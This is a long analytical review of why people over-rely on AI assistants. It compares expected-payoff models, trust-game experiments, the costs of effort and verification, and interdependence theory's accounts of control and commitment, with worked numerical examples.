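# Commitment and Expected Payoffs as Explanations of Overreliance on AI Assistants

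## What counts as relying too much on an AI assistant?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or when the person's own judgment would have been better. Researchers first studied it in autopilots and factory automation. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and relying too little "disuse". The same concern now applies to assistants such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models and give fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, and programmers who accept generated code with security holes even though they have the expertise to act differently.

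There are two competing explanations of overreliance. The first is that people weigh what they stand to gain and lose, the effort of doing or checking the work themselves, and the chance that the system errs, and they accept a wrong answer because that seemed the better choice at the time. The second comes from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley began to develop in the 1950s to describe how two people's choices affect each other's outcomes. In this explanation, people respond to how committed they are to an interaction, how much power the partner has over what they get, and whether incentives push them to go along against their inclination. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, turned the theory into formulas for trust between people and robots, and they report that their measures capture "overtrust" better than game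 theory does. Whether the measures help explain why someone copies a chatbot's mistake into a report depends largely on what "overtrust" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

### Trust and reliance

The most common definition of trust in this field, by John Lee and Katrina See, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability (quoted in Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, *Overtrusting robots*). Reliance is what the person then does, such as taking the suggested route or submitting the generated code. The person who decides whether to rely is the trustor, and the other party, human or machine, is the trustee.

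People can trust a source and still avoid it, or rely on one they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students who were comparing human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They thought poorly of AI's accuracy but used it constantly, and one admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Eight students' accounts of their own habits are enough to show that this combination exists, but not how common it is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people may also rely on AI to save time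 and reduce their workload, and neither reason requires confidence in the answer.

Some definitions do not separate overreliance from trust. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 119 software practitioners, defines overreliance as excessive trust beyond the system's capabilities. This makes one cause of overreliance part of its definition. A student who distrusts a chatbot but is stuck at two in the morning and hands in its wrong answer has relied on it too much without trusting it too much. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a related warning from reviews of the concept against treating observed dependence on a system as a stand-in for its trustworthiness.

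Game theorists use "trust" to mean the act of relying on someone. In their experiments, a person trusts by handing over money, whatever they feel about it, so "overtrust" in game theory means relying too much.

### The trust game

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe a simple trust game in *Trust versus Rationality*. A person receives $5 and can keep it or give it to a stranger. If the person gives it away, the sum grows to $20, and the stranger decides whether to return $10 or keep everything.

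Any situation of this kind fits a table with four outcomes. In each cell, A is the trustor's payoff and B is the trustee's.

| | Trustee proves trustworthy | Trustee proves untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts | A11, B11 | A12, B12 |
| Trustor does not trust | A21, B21 | A22, B22 |

In the money game A11 is 10, A12 is 0, and A21 and A22 are both 5, since someone who keeps the $5 never finds out what the stranger would have done. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The self-fulfilling property of trust*, require three inequalities before they call a situation a trust game. In the notation of the table they are:

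- **Exposure:** A12 is lower than A21 and A22. Misplaced trust leaves the trustor worse off than no trust.
- **Improvement:** A11 is higher than A21 and A22. Well-placed trust leaves the trustor better off than no trust.
- **Temptation:** B12 is higher than B11. Once trusted, the trustee gains more by betrayal than by honouring the trust.

Razin and Feigh list a fourth condition, mutual gain, that game theorists often add. It requires that the trustee prefer honouring trust to never having received it (B11 is higher than B21 and B22).

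These inequalities determine what two purely self-interested players would do. The trustor reasons backwards from the trustee's last move. A stranger who holds $20 and cares only about money keeps it, so the trustor would get nothing back for giving away the $5, and keeps the $5. The same reasoning applies to any sums that meet all the conditions, because temptation means that the trustee will betray, and exposure means that a trustor who foresees betrayal does better by refusing. Game theorists therefore predict no trust between such players, and call this result a subgame perfect equilibrium.

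Temptation is the disputed condition. The argument for requiring it is that trust seems pointless when the trustee has no reason to betray the trustor. Dunning and colleagues hold that if the trustor has enough leverage to force good behaviour, the situation hardly involves trust and "another word should be used altogether". Temptation can also be a matter of degree. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* measures it as the trustee's extra gain from betrayal divided by the trustee's largest payoff, which for the money game is (20 − 10)/20, or one half.

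Razin and Feigh would drop the condition that the trustee must stand to gain from betrayal. They find the standard set-up close to contradictory, because game theorists require this temptation, which makes trust irrational by construction, and then treat the trust that people show as a puzzle. In their second experiment, temptation and the equilibrium prediction had a correlation of −0.96, which makes them nearly one variable with the sign reversed. They also draw on everyday life. They wrote 34 scenarios, including asking a stranger to watch one's luggage and following a robot's guidance out of a fire, and seven of these implied that the trustee gained more by being trustworthy. Because they made up the scenarios, seven in 34 is not an estimate of how often this happens, but it does show that people face choices anyone would describe as trust even though nobody is tempted.

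Alan Wagner had earlier proposed conditions for trust in robots that leave out the trustee's payoffs. The trustor must act before knowing what the trustee will do. The trustee's behaviour must matter a lot to a trustor who trusts and little to one who does not. Successful trust must be the trustor's best outcome and betrayal the worst, and the trustor must think trustworthy behaviour likely enough. These conditions seem to fit an AI assistant better, because it is unclear what payoffs to assign a language model for right and wrong answers. If trust required the trustee to be tempted to betray the trustor, accepting a chatbot's answer might not count as trust.

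A smaller disagreement is over the bottom row, where laboratory games nearly always set A21 equal to A22. Razin and Feigh think that regret and satisfaction usually make the two differ. Their example is a driver deciding whether to let an autonomous car drive itself. The driver's payoff is −50 for taking the wheel and crashing when the car would have managed, and 30 for taking the wheel and later learning that the system was faulty.

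### Three standards of excess

The first standard compares behaviour with the equilibrium prediction, so anyone who trusts when two self-interested players would not has "overtrusted". In the two original studies that Dunning and colleagues describe, 64% and 56% of participants gave their money to a stranger, while the prediction was that none would. Participants also overtrusted by a less strict standard, based on their own beliefs. On average, they put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, but to gamble $5 on winning $10 they required chances of 62% and 75%, respectively. Only about 30% in each study thought the chance of getting money back was at least as high as the chance they required for the gamble.

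However, 79% of the strangers in the first study and 90% in the second chose to give money back, so handing over $5 returned about $7.90 and $9 on average, respectively. Trust that was excessive by the equilibrium prediction was therefore justified by how the strangers actually behaved.

The second standard is whether a person trusts the trustee more than its record of reliability warrants. Lee and See's definition of overtrust as poor calibration between a person's trust and a system's capabilities fits this standard. So does a later definition by Wagner and colleagues, quoted by Aroyo and colleagues, in which the person underestimates the loss from a failure, the chance of one, or both. Participants at Aroyo and colleagues' workshop found it hard to settle on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust, but they agreed that it involves expecting more of a system than it can do.

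Using reliability as the standard raises the question of what information should go into the estimate, which Fok and Weld (2023) discuss in *In Search of Verifiability*. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong on snow, so an experienced photographer overrides it there. On a ski slope, trusting the camera as much as its general record supports would be trusting it too much. Fok and Weld also compare the system with the person, which Lee and See's definition does not do. In their terms, strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the AI's recommendation in cases where the AI should be expected to do better than the person, and rejects it otherwise. This comparison matters because someone can know exactly how accurate a mediocre system is and still be wrong to use it for work they do better themselves.

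The third standard applies to individual answers. A person relies too much when they accept wrong output that their own judgment would have corrected. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the strict version, in which the user's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the user switched. Many experimenters use a looser version that counts any wrong advice the user ends up following, even if the user's first answer was also wrong. The strict version excludes those cases because the advice may not have changed the answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the looser version and ten the strict one. Agreement between the human and the AI is hard to interpret, which is also why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases where their recommendations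 differ.

Fok and Weld object to any standard that grades decisions by their outcome. Such a standard can't be applied until the result is known, and it can give different grades to two decisions that were indistinguishable when they were made. For example, two loan applicants may look identical and receive the same AI forecast, but one repays and the other defaults. In their strongest example, a person who is right 60% of the time is advised by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, which happens to be one of the rare wrong ones. The decision was correct by the reliability standard. It was overreliance by the loose version of the third standard, and also by the strict version if the person's first answer had been right.

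Their objection seems right as a judgment of the person's choice. But a hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses its doctors let through still has to count them, however sensible each decision was. Counting is harder with language models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, an answer can be partly right, and advice about a career or a relationship may have no correct version to compare it with.

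Game theorists mostly use the equilibrium standard, and researchers on AI assistants mostly use the other two. This limits how far findings in one field apply to the other. Razin and Feigh set out to explain why people trust more than the equilibrium prediction, but much of that trust may be sensible, so explaining it does not by itself explain why people accept wrong answers from a machine.

### A running example

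Suppose that a user needs to find the notice period in a long contract. The user can accept an assistant's answer, which is worth 10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. Or the user can read the contract alone, which gives the right answer 90% of the time and costs 6 in effort. Working alone is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) − 6 = 1 on average. For an assistant, proving trustworthy just means giving the right answer, so the trustor's half of the payoff table looks like this:

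| | Assistant is right | Assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the answer | 10 | −20 |
| User does the work alone | 1 | 1 |

Exposure holds, since −20 is less than 1, and so does improvement, since 10 is more than 1. The trustee's payoffs are blank, so we can't make an equilibrium prediction, but we can still use the other two standards. The bottom row has the same number twice because the example ignores regret and satisfaction, and because it assumes that contracts that defeat the assistant are no harder for the user than others. In practice they may well be harder. The table includes the user's effort because a user can have good reason to accept an answer they could have improved if improving it takes an afternoon. The table does not include how often the assistant is right.

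## How do expected payoffs explain overreliance?

The contract example doesn't yet include how often the assistant is right, and the user's choice depends on it. Suppose the user thinks the answer is right with probability p. Accepting it is then worth p × A11 + (1 − p) × A12 on average, and doing the work alone is worth p × A21 + (1 − p) × A22. A user who wants the higher average accepts whenever accepting is worth at least as much as working alone. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

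p* = (A22 − A12) / (A11 + A22 − A12 − A21)

The numerator is what the user loses by accepting a wrong answer. The denominator is that loss plus what the user gains by accepting a right one. For the contract, the loss is 1 − (−20) = 21 and the gain is 10 − 1 = 9, so p* = 21/30 = 0.7. The user should accept if the assistant is right at least 70% of the time.

A user who would regret spending an hour on the contract only to learn that the assistant had it right might value that outcome at −5 instead of 1. This regret lowers the break-even probability to 21/36, or about 0.58, although the assistant is no more accurate than before. The trust index, which the next section defines, also comes from the payoff table but does not include p.

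### Two models of the trustor

In both the equilibrium prediction and the expected-payoff model, the trustor picks whatever pays best, so people often treat them as one theory, but they differ in what the trustor believes. The equilibrium prediction assumes that the trustee is self-interested and that the trustor knows it, so in a game with temptation p is zero and nobody trusts. The expected-payoff model allows the trustor to believe anything. In the $5 game of the previous section, the break-even probability is 5/10, so under this model someone who thinks 60% of strangers return the money should hand it over, even though the equilibrium prediction is that nobody will.

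Most later trust games are based on the experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). The experimenters gave $10 to each student in 32 pairs. One student could send any part of their $10 to an anonymous partner, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. Each pair played once and the decisions stayed anonymous, so reputation and punishment could not protect the sender. The equilibrium prediction is again that nobody sends anything.

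Thirty of the 32 senders sent money, according to EconPort's handbook summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent all $10. Senders got back about 50 cents less than they had sent overall, though those who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. Berg and colleagues then showed a new group what the first group had done, including that 12 of the 28 partners who received more than the minimum had returned a dollar or nothing. The new senders still sent $5.36 on average and got back $6.46, which suggests that the first senders' trust didn't depend only on failing to foresee such low returns.

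The researchers reasoned that senders must have expected to gain, and then asked, "given the noncooperative prediction, why would they believe this?" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021)). The expectation is easy to explain in the expected-payoff model, because senders may have thought that many people are decent. Partners who returned more than the sender had sent were about as common as those who kept nearly everything, so this belief was not foolish.

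The senders may have had reasons other than expected money. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that trustors lost money on average in many later studies too, so people who saw trust purely as an investment "would keep making bad investments". Yet according to Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman's summary in *The Trust-Building Game* (2025), the same researchers found that expected returns were the main driver of the decision to trust. *Reciprocal Motives* raises the possibility that some senders in this experiment were also generous and liked their partner to have more.

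A researcher can account for generosity in the payoff table by raising A11 and A12, and can also include pride, guilt or a dislike of seeming rude. The expected-payoff model can therefore fit nearly any choice after the fact. To test it, a researcher must measure payoffs or beliefs separately, or vary one of them and see whether behaviour changes.

### Betrayal aversion

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, ran such a test. Participants could take a certain $10 or a chance of getting either $15 or $8. The break-even probability of getting $15 is (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29. The researchers asked each person for the lowest chance of the $15 at which they would give up the certain $10. People had no reason to misstate it, because the real chance was already fixed and their answer only determined whether they took the risk.

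The three versions of the experiment differed in what settled the outcome:

- **Lottery:** 25 people decided for themselves alone, and a draw of marbles settled the result. Their average minimum was 0.37.
- **Lottery with a passive partner:** 29 people faced the same draw, but it also paid a second person, who got $15 when the decider got $15 and $22 when the decider got $8. The average minimum was 0.32.
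- **Trust game:** 31 people faced the same payoffs for both parties, but the second person chose the result. The average minimum was 0.54.

The payoffs to both people are the same in the trust game as with the passive partner, but participants wanted a much better chance before they would depend on someone's choice. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the reason betrayal aversion, a dislike of being let down by a person that goes beyond the lost money. If we put 0.54 back into the formula and count money at face value, a betrayed trustor who received $8 would have to value the outcome at only about $4.

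The reluctance may instead come from a dislike of giving up control or of having to judge a stranger's character, and the data from this experiment cannot separate these explanations from betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had let them down, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, later found the same reluctance in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman. In *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had people choose between keeping a small sum and risking half of it to double it, where either chance or a partner could cause the loss. People took fewer risks with the partner, and in the model that best fitted their choices, betrayal discouraged cooperation more than the financial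 loss did. The journal's reviewers wanted a better justification for that modelling.

An expected-payoff model can account for betrayal aversion by lowering A12. But the model then predicts less trust, so this change can't explain why anyone trusts too much. It also makes the results of Dunning and colleagues harder to explain, since many of their participants gave money to a stranger at odds they would have refused in a gamble. To explain those choices, the model would have to include a reason why keeping the $5 was unpleasant, such as not wanting to insult the stranger.

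Betrayal aversion matters for AI assistants mainly if users don't feel it toward them. If a user treats a chatbot's mistake as bad luck, like drawing a losing marble, then A12 contains only the loss from the mistake, and the user will accept advice from the chatbot at a lower accuracy than they would demand of a colleague. The trust games against language models discussed later bear on whether users see chatbot mistakes this way.

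### Effort as a reason to accept

So far the user's effort has been hidden inside the bottom row of the table. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, bring it out, building on an earlier model by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. A person sees an AI's recommendation and either accepts it or solves the task alone. A right final answer earns a reward and a wrong one incurs a penalty, whoever produced it. Solving alone also costs effort, whether or not it succeeds. Writing P_AI for the chance that the AI is right and P_H for the chance that the person would be right working alone, the two options are worth:

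- Accept: P_AI × reward − (1 − P_AI) × penalty
- Solve: P_H × reward − (1 − P_H) × penalty − effort

Multiplying out the brackets leaves "minus penalty" on both sides, where it cancels. Accepting is then at least as good when P_AI × (reward + penalty) is at least P_H × (reward + penalty) − effort. Dividing by reward plus penalty gives the rule:

Accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − effort / (reward + penalty)

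In the contract example, the reward is 10, the penalty is 20, the effort is 6 and P_H is 0.9. The threshold is 0.9 − 6/30 = 0.7, the same as before, because this is the break-even formula for the case where A21 equals A22, with the value of working alone written out.

Now suppose the assistant is right 75% of the time, the user working alone would be right 90% of the time, and the user knows both figures. Accepting is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, and working alone is worth 1, so a rational user accepts. They will get the notice period wrong in one contract out of four instead of one in ten. This is overreliance by the standard that compares the system's accuracy with the person's. But the user's trust is already calibrated, so telling them how accurate the assistant is would not change their decision.

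Whether the user has made a mistake depends on who bears the consequences. If the user bears both the effort and the consequences, they have chosen well, and Holstein and colleagues accept that workers may reasonably trade a little accuracy for less effort when stakes are low. An employer who bears the consequences of the wrong notice period but none of the effort will judge the choice differently. I think the payoff model is best at explaining this kind of overreliance, where the person relying and the person harmed have different payoff tables.

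Under the rule, the gap between the threshold and the user's own accuracy shrinks as the stakes rise, which experimenters can test. If the reward and the penalty in the contract example were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.9 − 6/300 = 0.88, and the user would no longer accept an assistant that is right 75% of the time.

Another way to close the gap is to pay users a bonus when they solve the task alone and get it right. This adds P_H × bonus to the value of solving, and the threshold becomes P_H + (P_H × bonus − effort) / (reward + penalty). The fraction is zero when the bonus equals effort / P_H. For the contract, that is 6/0.9, or about 6.67, and the user then accepts only if the assistant is right at least 90% of the time. The bonus has to exceed the effort because the user collects it only when they succeed.

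### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online, 60 for each of three payment schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or moved to a screen without it to pick a category themselves. The time limit discouraged effort on any one photograph, because time spent on it left less for the rest. The researchers chose ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better.

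Without a bonus, participants earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The fixed bonus scheme paid 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 more if the participant had chosen to work alone. The targeted scheme also paid 3 pence for a correct answer, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only to photographs where the AI had low confidence. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
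|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label, all photographs | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Correct answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

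Both bonuses cut reliance sharply, but mostly where the AI was the better judge and accepting its label was sensible. Acceptance fell much less on photographs where people do better than the AI, which is the table's closest measure of overreliance. There it dropped from 22% to 15% with one bonus and 13% with the other.

The fixed bonus also led people to game the scheme by choosing to work alone and then entering the AI's label, which they had just seen. Some of the matching labels must reflect honest agreement, since even people without a bonus produced them 17% of the time, but participants were open about their motives. One wrote that when the AI agreed with them, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". The remedy failed in these cases, but the gaming is rather good evidence for the theory. Copying a label takes almost no effort and earned 3 pence more than accepting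 it, so a payoff-maximiser should copy it.

The effect on accuracy is weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report that the targeted bonus significantly raised overall accuracy and the fixed one significantly lowered it, but both differences are about one percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation. In groups of 60, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but they report values of 5 and 6. They gave more weight to participants whose results varied less, and they seem to have treated the sample as far larger than it was. The weighting is probably also why the 13.0% in the table is lower than the fixed-bonus figures for separate types of photograph. The drop in overall reliance is well over a standard deviation and would remain significant under any reasonable analysis, but the accuracy gain might not.

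The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect the model predicts, but not the exact threshold. Nobody measured what the effort was worth to each participant, so we can't tell whether people switched at the threshold the formula gives.

### The cost of checking

Besides accepting the assistant's answer or working alone, a user can check the answer, which often takes less effort than starting from nothing. Suppose the assistant points to the clause it relied on, checking always reveals a wrong answer, and a user who finds one then reads the contract alone. With an assistant that is right 75% of the time, checking is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, minus the effort of checking. Accepting unchecked is worth 2.5. Checking is therefore better if it takes less than 5.25 in effort, slightly below the 6 for the whole task. If the assistant gives only a bare answer, the user may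 have to read the entire contract to check it, and would then do better to accept the answer and take the risk.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to account for earlier experiments in which explaining an AI's answers didn't make people better at catching its errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took as much work as doing the task itself. In their five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance by how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

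In small mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could easily solve those mazes themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, highlighting reduced overreliance because people could see a wrong path run through a wall. Writing the same path out as "left, left, up, right" was no better than giving no explanation. When the highlighting changed colour after the path hit a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less in the largest mazes when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

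These studies are good evidence that effort and rewards affect reliance. They don't show that trust or relationships are unimportant, because the researchers deliberately kept those constant by giving the AI no name or personality, calling its answers suggestions, and withholding feedback during the main task. People without explanations overrelied more as mazes got harder, but they may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, or they may have tried to check and failed.

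More recent work on language models partly supports this explanation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. Showing the fact-checker's verdict, confidence and reasoning led people to overrely on it. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found helped when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This makes sense in terms of effort, because quotations make checking easier, and without a verdict people have nothing to accept unchecked. As people got better at the task with practice, however, even the quotations stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Checking is also less certain here than in the mazes, where anyone who traces a path long enough will see the wall. A person can search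 the web for a long time and still not know whether a claim is true.

Users' own accounts also support this explanation. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter described checking according to how serious a mistake would be, much as the model implies. But when people didn't check, the usual reason seemed to be that they lacked the knowledge. Self-reports probably overstate how much people check, so the 38% figure may be too high.

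Economists have begun to build the same trade-off into models of the AI market. In a numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), users choose how carefully to check, and a provider chooses between a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time and a more expensive one that is wrong 13% of the time. When few users have much to lose, the cheap model is the better choice, and users make up for its errors by checking more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that automation keeps getting cheaper while checking depends on scarce experts and slow feedback, so firms will increasingly use AI output that nobody has verified. In terms of the contract example, accepting the output saves more effort as the task gets longer, and a rational user will give up more accuracy.

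### Where beliefs come from

All these calculations take p as given. Holstein and colleagues assume that the AI's confidence scores are accurate and that people believe them. Users of ordinary assistants have to estimate p themselves, and the expected-payoff model doesn't explain how they do it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how much depends on this estimate. The researchers ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one study with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With those payoffs, answering makes sense only for someone who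 is at least 50% sure.

Among people playing for money, those without AI declined to answer 21% of the questions and got 33% right. Those who could ask the AI declined 2% and got 17% right, so their average answer lost money. Yet their average confidence was 73.5, compared with 37.7 for those without AI. If those ratings can be read as percentages, people with AI were right to answer given what they believed, but they overestimated their chance of being correct.

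Money did have some effect. When people in this study had something to lose, they asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they gave more right answers. In a follow-up that reminded people of the stakes before each question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. Incentives changed behavior in the direction the payoff model implies but left most of the problem in place, as we would expect if people are sincerely confident in a wrong answer. Higher stakes give them a reason to act more carefully on their beliefs, but no evidence that those beliefs are false.

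Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong, because the participants had no way of knowing that the questions were selected to defeat the AI. When the researchers tried three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. As with the photographer on the ski slope, a belief that fits the general record can be badly wrong for the case at hand.

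Experience may not correct such beliefs. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users who repeatedly chose between working alone, accepting an AI's answer and checking it. They chose by comparing expected payoffs, with some randomness, and updated their beliefs after every task. They learned the AI's true quality only when they checked. When they accepted an answer unchecked, they received weaker evidence that made the AI look better than it was. Biswas built this asymmetry in, so the simulation can't show that real users learn this way, but real users who rarely check may also learn little about whether they should check more. A user who accepts the wrong notice period, for example, may not find out for a year, if ever, and will count the answer as a success until then.

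Other people's habits also affect overreliance in the simulation. With a poor AI and hard tasks, overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when users could see their neighbours accepting answers unchecked and this made doing the same more attractive. The scale weights unchecked answers by how wrong they were. Sharing experiences with neighbours alone brought users' beliefs closer together without raising the average. Letting users see when their neighbours checked answers reversed the rise.

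## What do commitment and coercion mean in interdependence theory?

Interdependence theorists use the same kind of payoff table as the expected-payoff model, but they use it to work out how much each person's outcomes depend on the other person. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley supplied the table and the idea that it contains different kinds of control. Other researchers later gave "commitment" and "coercion" their present meanings, which differ somewhat from the everyday ones.

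### Three kinds of control

Thibaut and Kelley set out interdependence theory in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) and completed it in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). According to Machia, Agnew and Arriaga, its core tenet is that situations are central to understanding how people interact. The theory describes each situation with a table that lists what each person can do and what each person gets, in rewards minus costs, from every combination of choices.

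Griffin's *Social Exchange Theory* uses the example of two murder suspects in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, each gets a short jail term, worth 6. If both confess, each gets a life sentence, worth 3. If only one confesses, he goes free, worth 9, and the other hangs, worth 0. Each number is the value of an outcome's good parts minus its bad parts. For the life sentence, a suspect might count 14 for human company, the hope of parole and the relief of escaping execution, then subtract 11 for boredom, fear of other prisoners and the loss of freedom, which leaves 3.

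Thibaut and Kelley split each person's outcomes into three parts. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, illustrate them with a sales manager and a credit manager who must each approve or reject an order from a new customer:

- **Reflexive control** is the part that depends on the person's own choice. The credit manager wants to avoid bad debts and loses 4 by approving the order, whatever the sales manager does.
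- **Fate control** is the part that depends on the partner's choice. The sales manager earns more when sales are high and gains 5 if the credit manager approves, whatever the sales manager does.
- **Behaviour control** is the part that depends on how the two choices combine. The credit manager gains 2 if both managers make the same decision, so the sales manager can give the credit manager a reason to switch by switching first.

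Razin and Feigh call the third kind bilateral control, and other recent writers call it joint control. The arithmetic is the same as in an analysis of variance, which separates the effects of two factors from each other and from their interaction.

Fate control lets one person make another better or worse off, but it gives the other person no reason to prefer one action to another. The sales manager gets the 5 from the credit manager's approval either way, so the approval can't influence what the sales manager does. Thibaut and Kelley noted that a partner can convert fate control into behaviour control by attaching a condition, as the credit manager would by offering to approve this order only if the sales manager drops another one. Razin and Feigh's account of coercion has a problem because fate control can't influence a person's choice without such a condition.

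Victor and Blackburn combine the three parts into an index of dependence, (FC² + BC²) / (RC² + FC² + BC²). It runs from 0, for someone whose outcomes depend only on their own choices, to 1, for someone whose own choice makes no difference by itself. The sales manager scores 1. The credit manager scores 4/20, or 0.2, although Victor and Blackburn print 0.33, which is the result without squaring the terms. Squaring removes the signs, so the index measures how much power the partner has but not which action the person leans toward.

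### Satisfaction and alternatives

Thibaut and Kelley also described two standards people use to judge their outcomes. The comparison level is what a person expects, based mostly on past experience. In Griffin's example, a clerical worker who expects $8 an hour is satisfied with $9 and feels exploited at $7. The comparison level for alternatives is the best outcome the person could get elsewhere, and they will leave if their current outcomes fall below it.

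The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same relationship. A contented employee may leave for a better job, and someone in a loveless marriage may stay because being alone looks worse. According to *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* (2010), the comparison level determines satisfaction and the comparison level for alternatives affects commitment, but researchers have studied the second almost exclusively.

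The further a person's outcomes exceed what they could get elsewhere, the more they depend on their partner and the more power the partner has over them. Griffin calls the extreme cases nonvoluntary relationships. In these, such as a prisoner's relationship with a prison, the alternatives are so bad that the person stays however dissatisfied they are. This part of the original theory comes closest to the ordinary meaning of coercion.

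Thibaut and Kelley set the comparison level for alternatives at zero, so every number in a table measures how much better or worse an outcome is than leaving. If a person's alternatives improve, all of that person's numbers in the table fall by the same amount. But the three kinds of control stay the same, because each is a difference between outcomes.

### The table people act on

People often choose less selfishly than the payoff table implies they should. Thibaut and Kelley proposed that people don't act directly on the table the situation gives them, which they called the given matrix. People first mentally convert it into a different table, the effective matrix, and act on that. Thibaut and Kelley called this mental step transformation.

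In the example of the two suspects, each man does 3 better by confessing, whatever the other does. Now suppose each cares about the other's outcome as much as his own and adds the two together. Each then values mutual silence at 6 + 6 = 12, one confession at 9, and two confessions at 6. Each man now does 3 better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. Other people may want equal outcomes, or want to come out ahead of their partner. Norms can also alter the payoffs, for example when fellow prisoners despise an informer.

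Griffin asks whether these transformations are testable refinements or attempts to rescue failed hypotheses. The same doubt applies to the expected-payoff model when researchers adjust payoffs after the fact. Transformation also affects how to interpret any measure computed from a table. The suspects' reflexive control favored confessing in the given matrix and favored silence equally strongly in the effective matrix. A researcher who calculates reflexive control from money payoffs may therefore get its direction wrong for someone who cares about the partner.

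### Commitment as a feeling

Caryl Rusbult developed the investment model to explain why people stay in unsatisfying relationships when they seem to have better options. In this model, commitment is a psychological state that consists of the intention to stay and the attachment that goes with it. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Satisfaction raises commitment and good alternatives lower it, as Thibaut and Kelley's theory would suggest. Rusbult added investments, which also raise commitment. These include what people put into a relationship, such as money, time and effort, and what they acquire through it and would lose by leaving, such as a shared house or shared memories. Rusbult weighted each investment by its importance to the person and added up the results.

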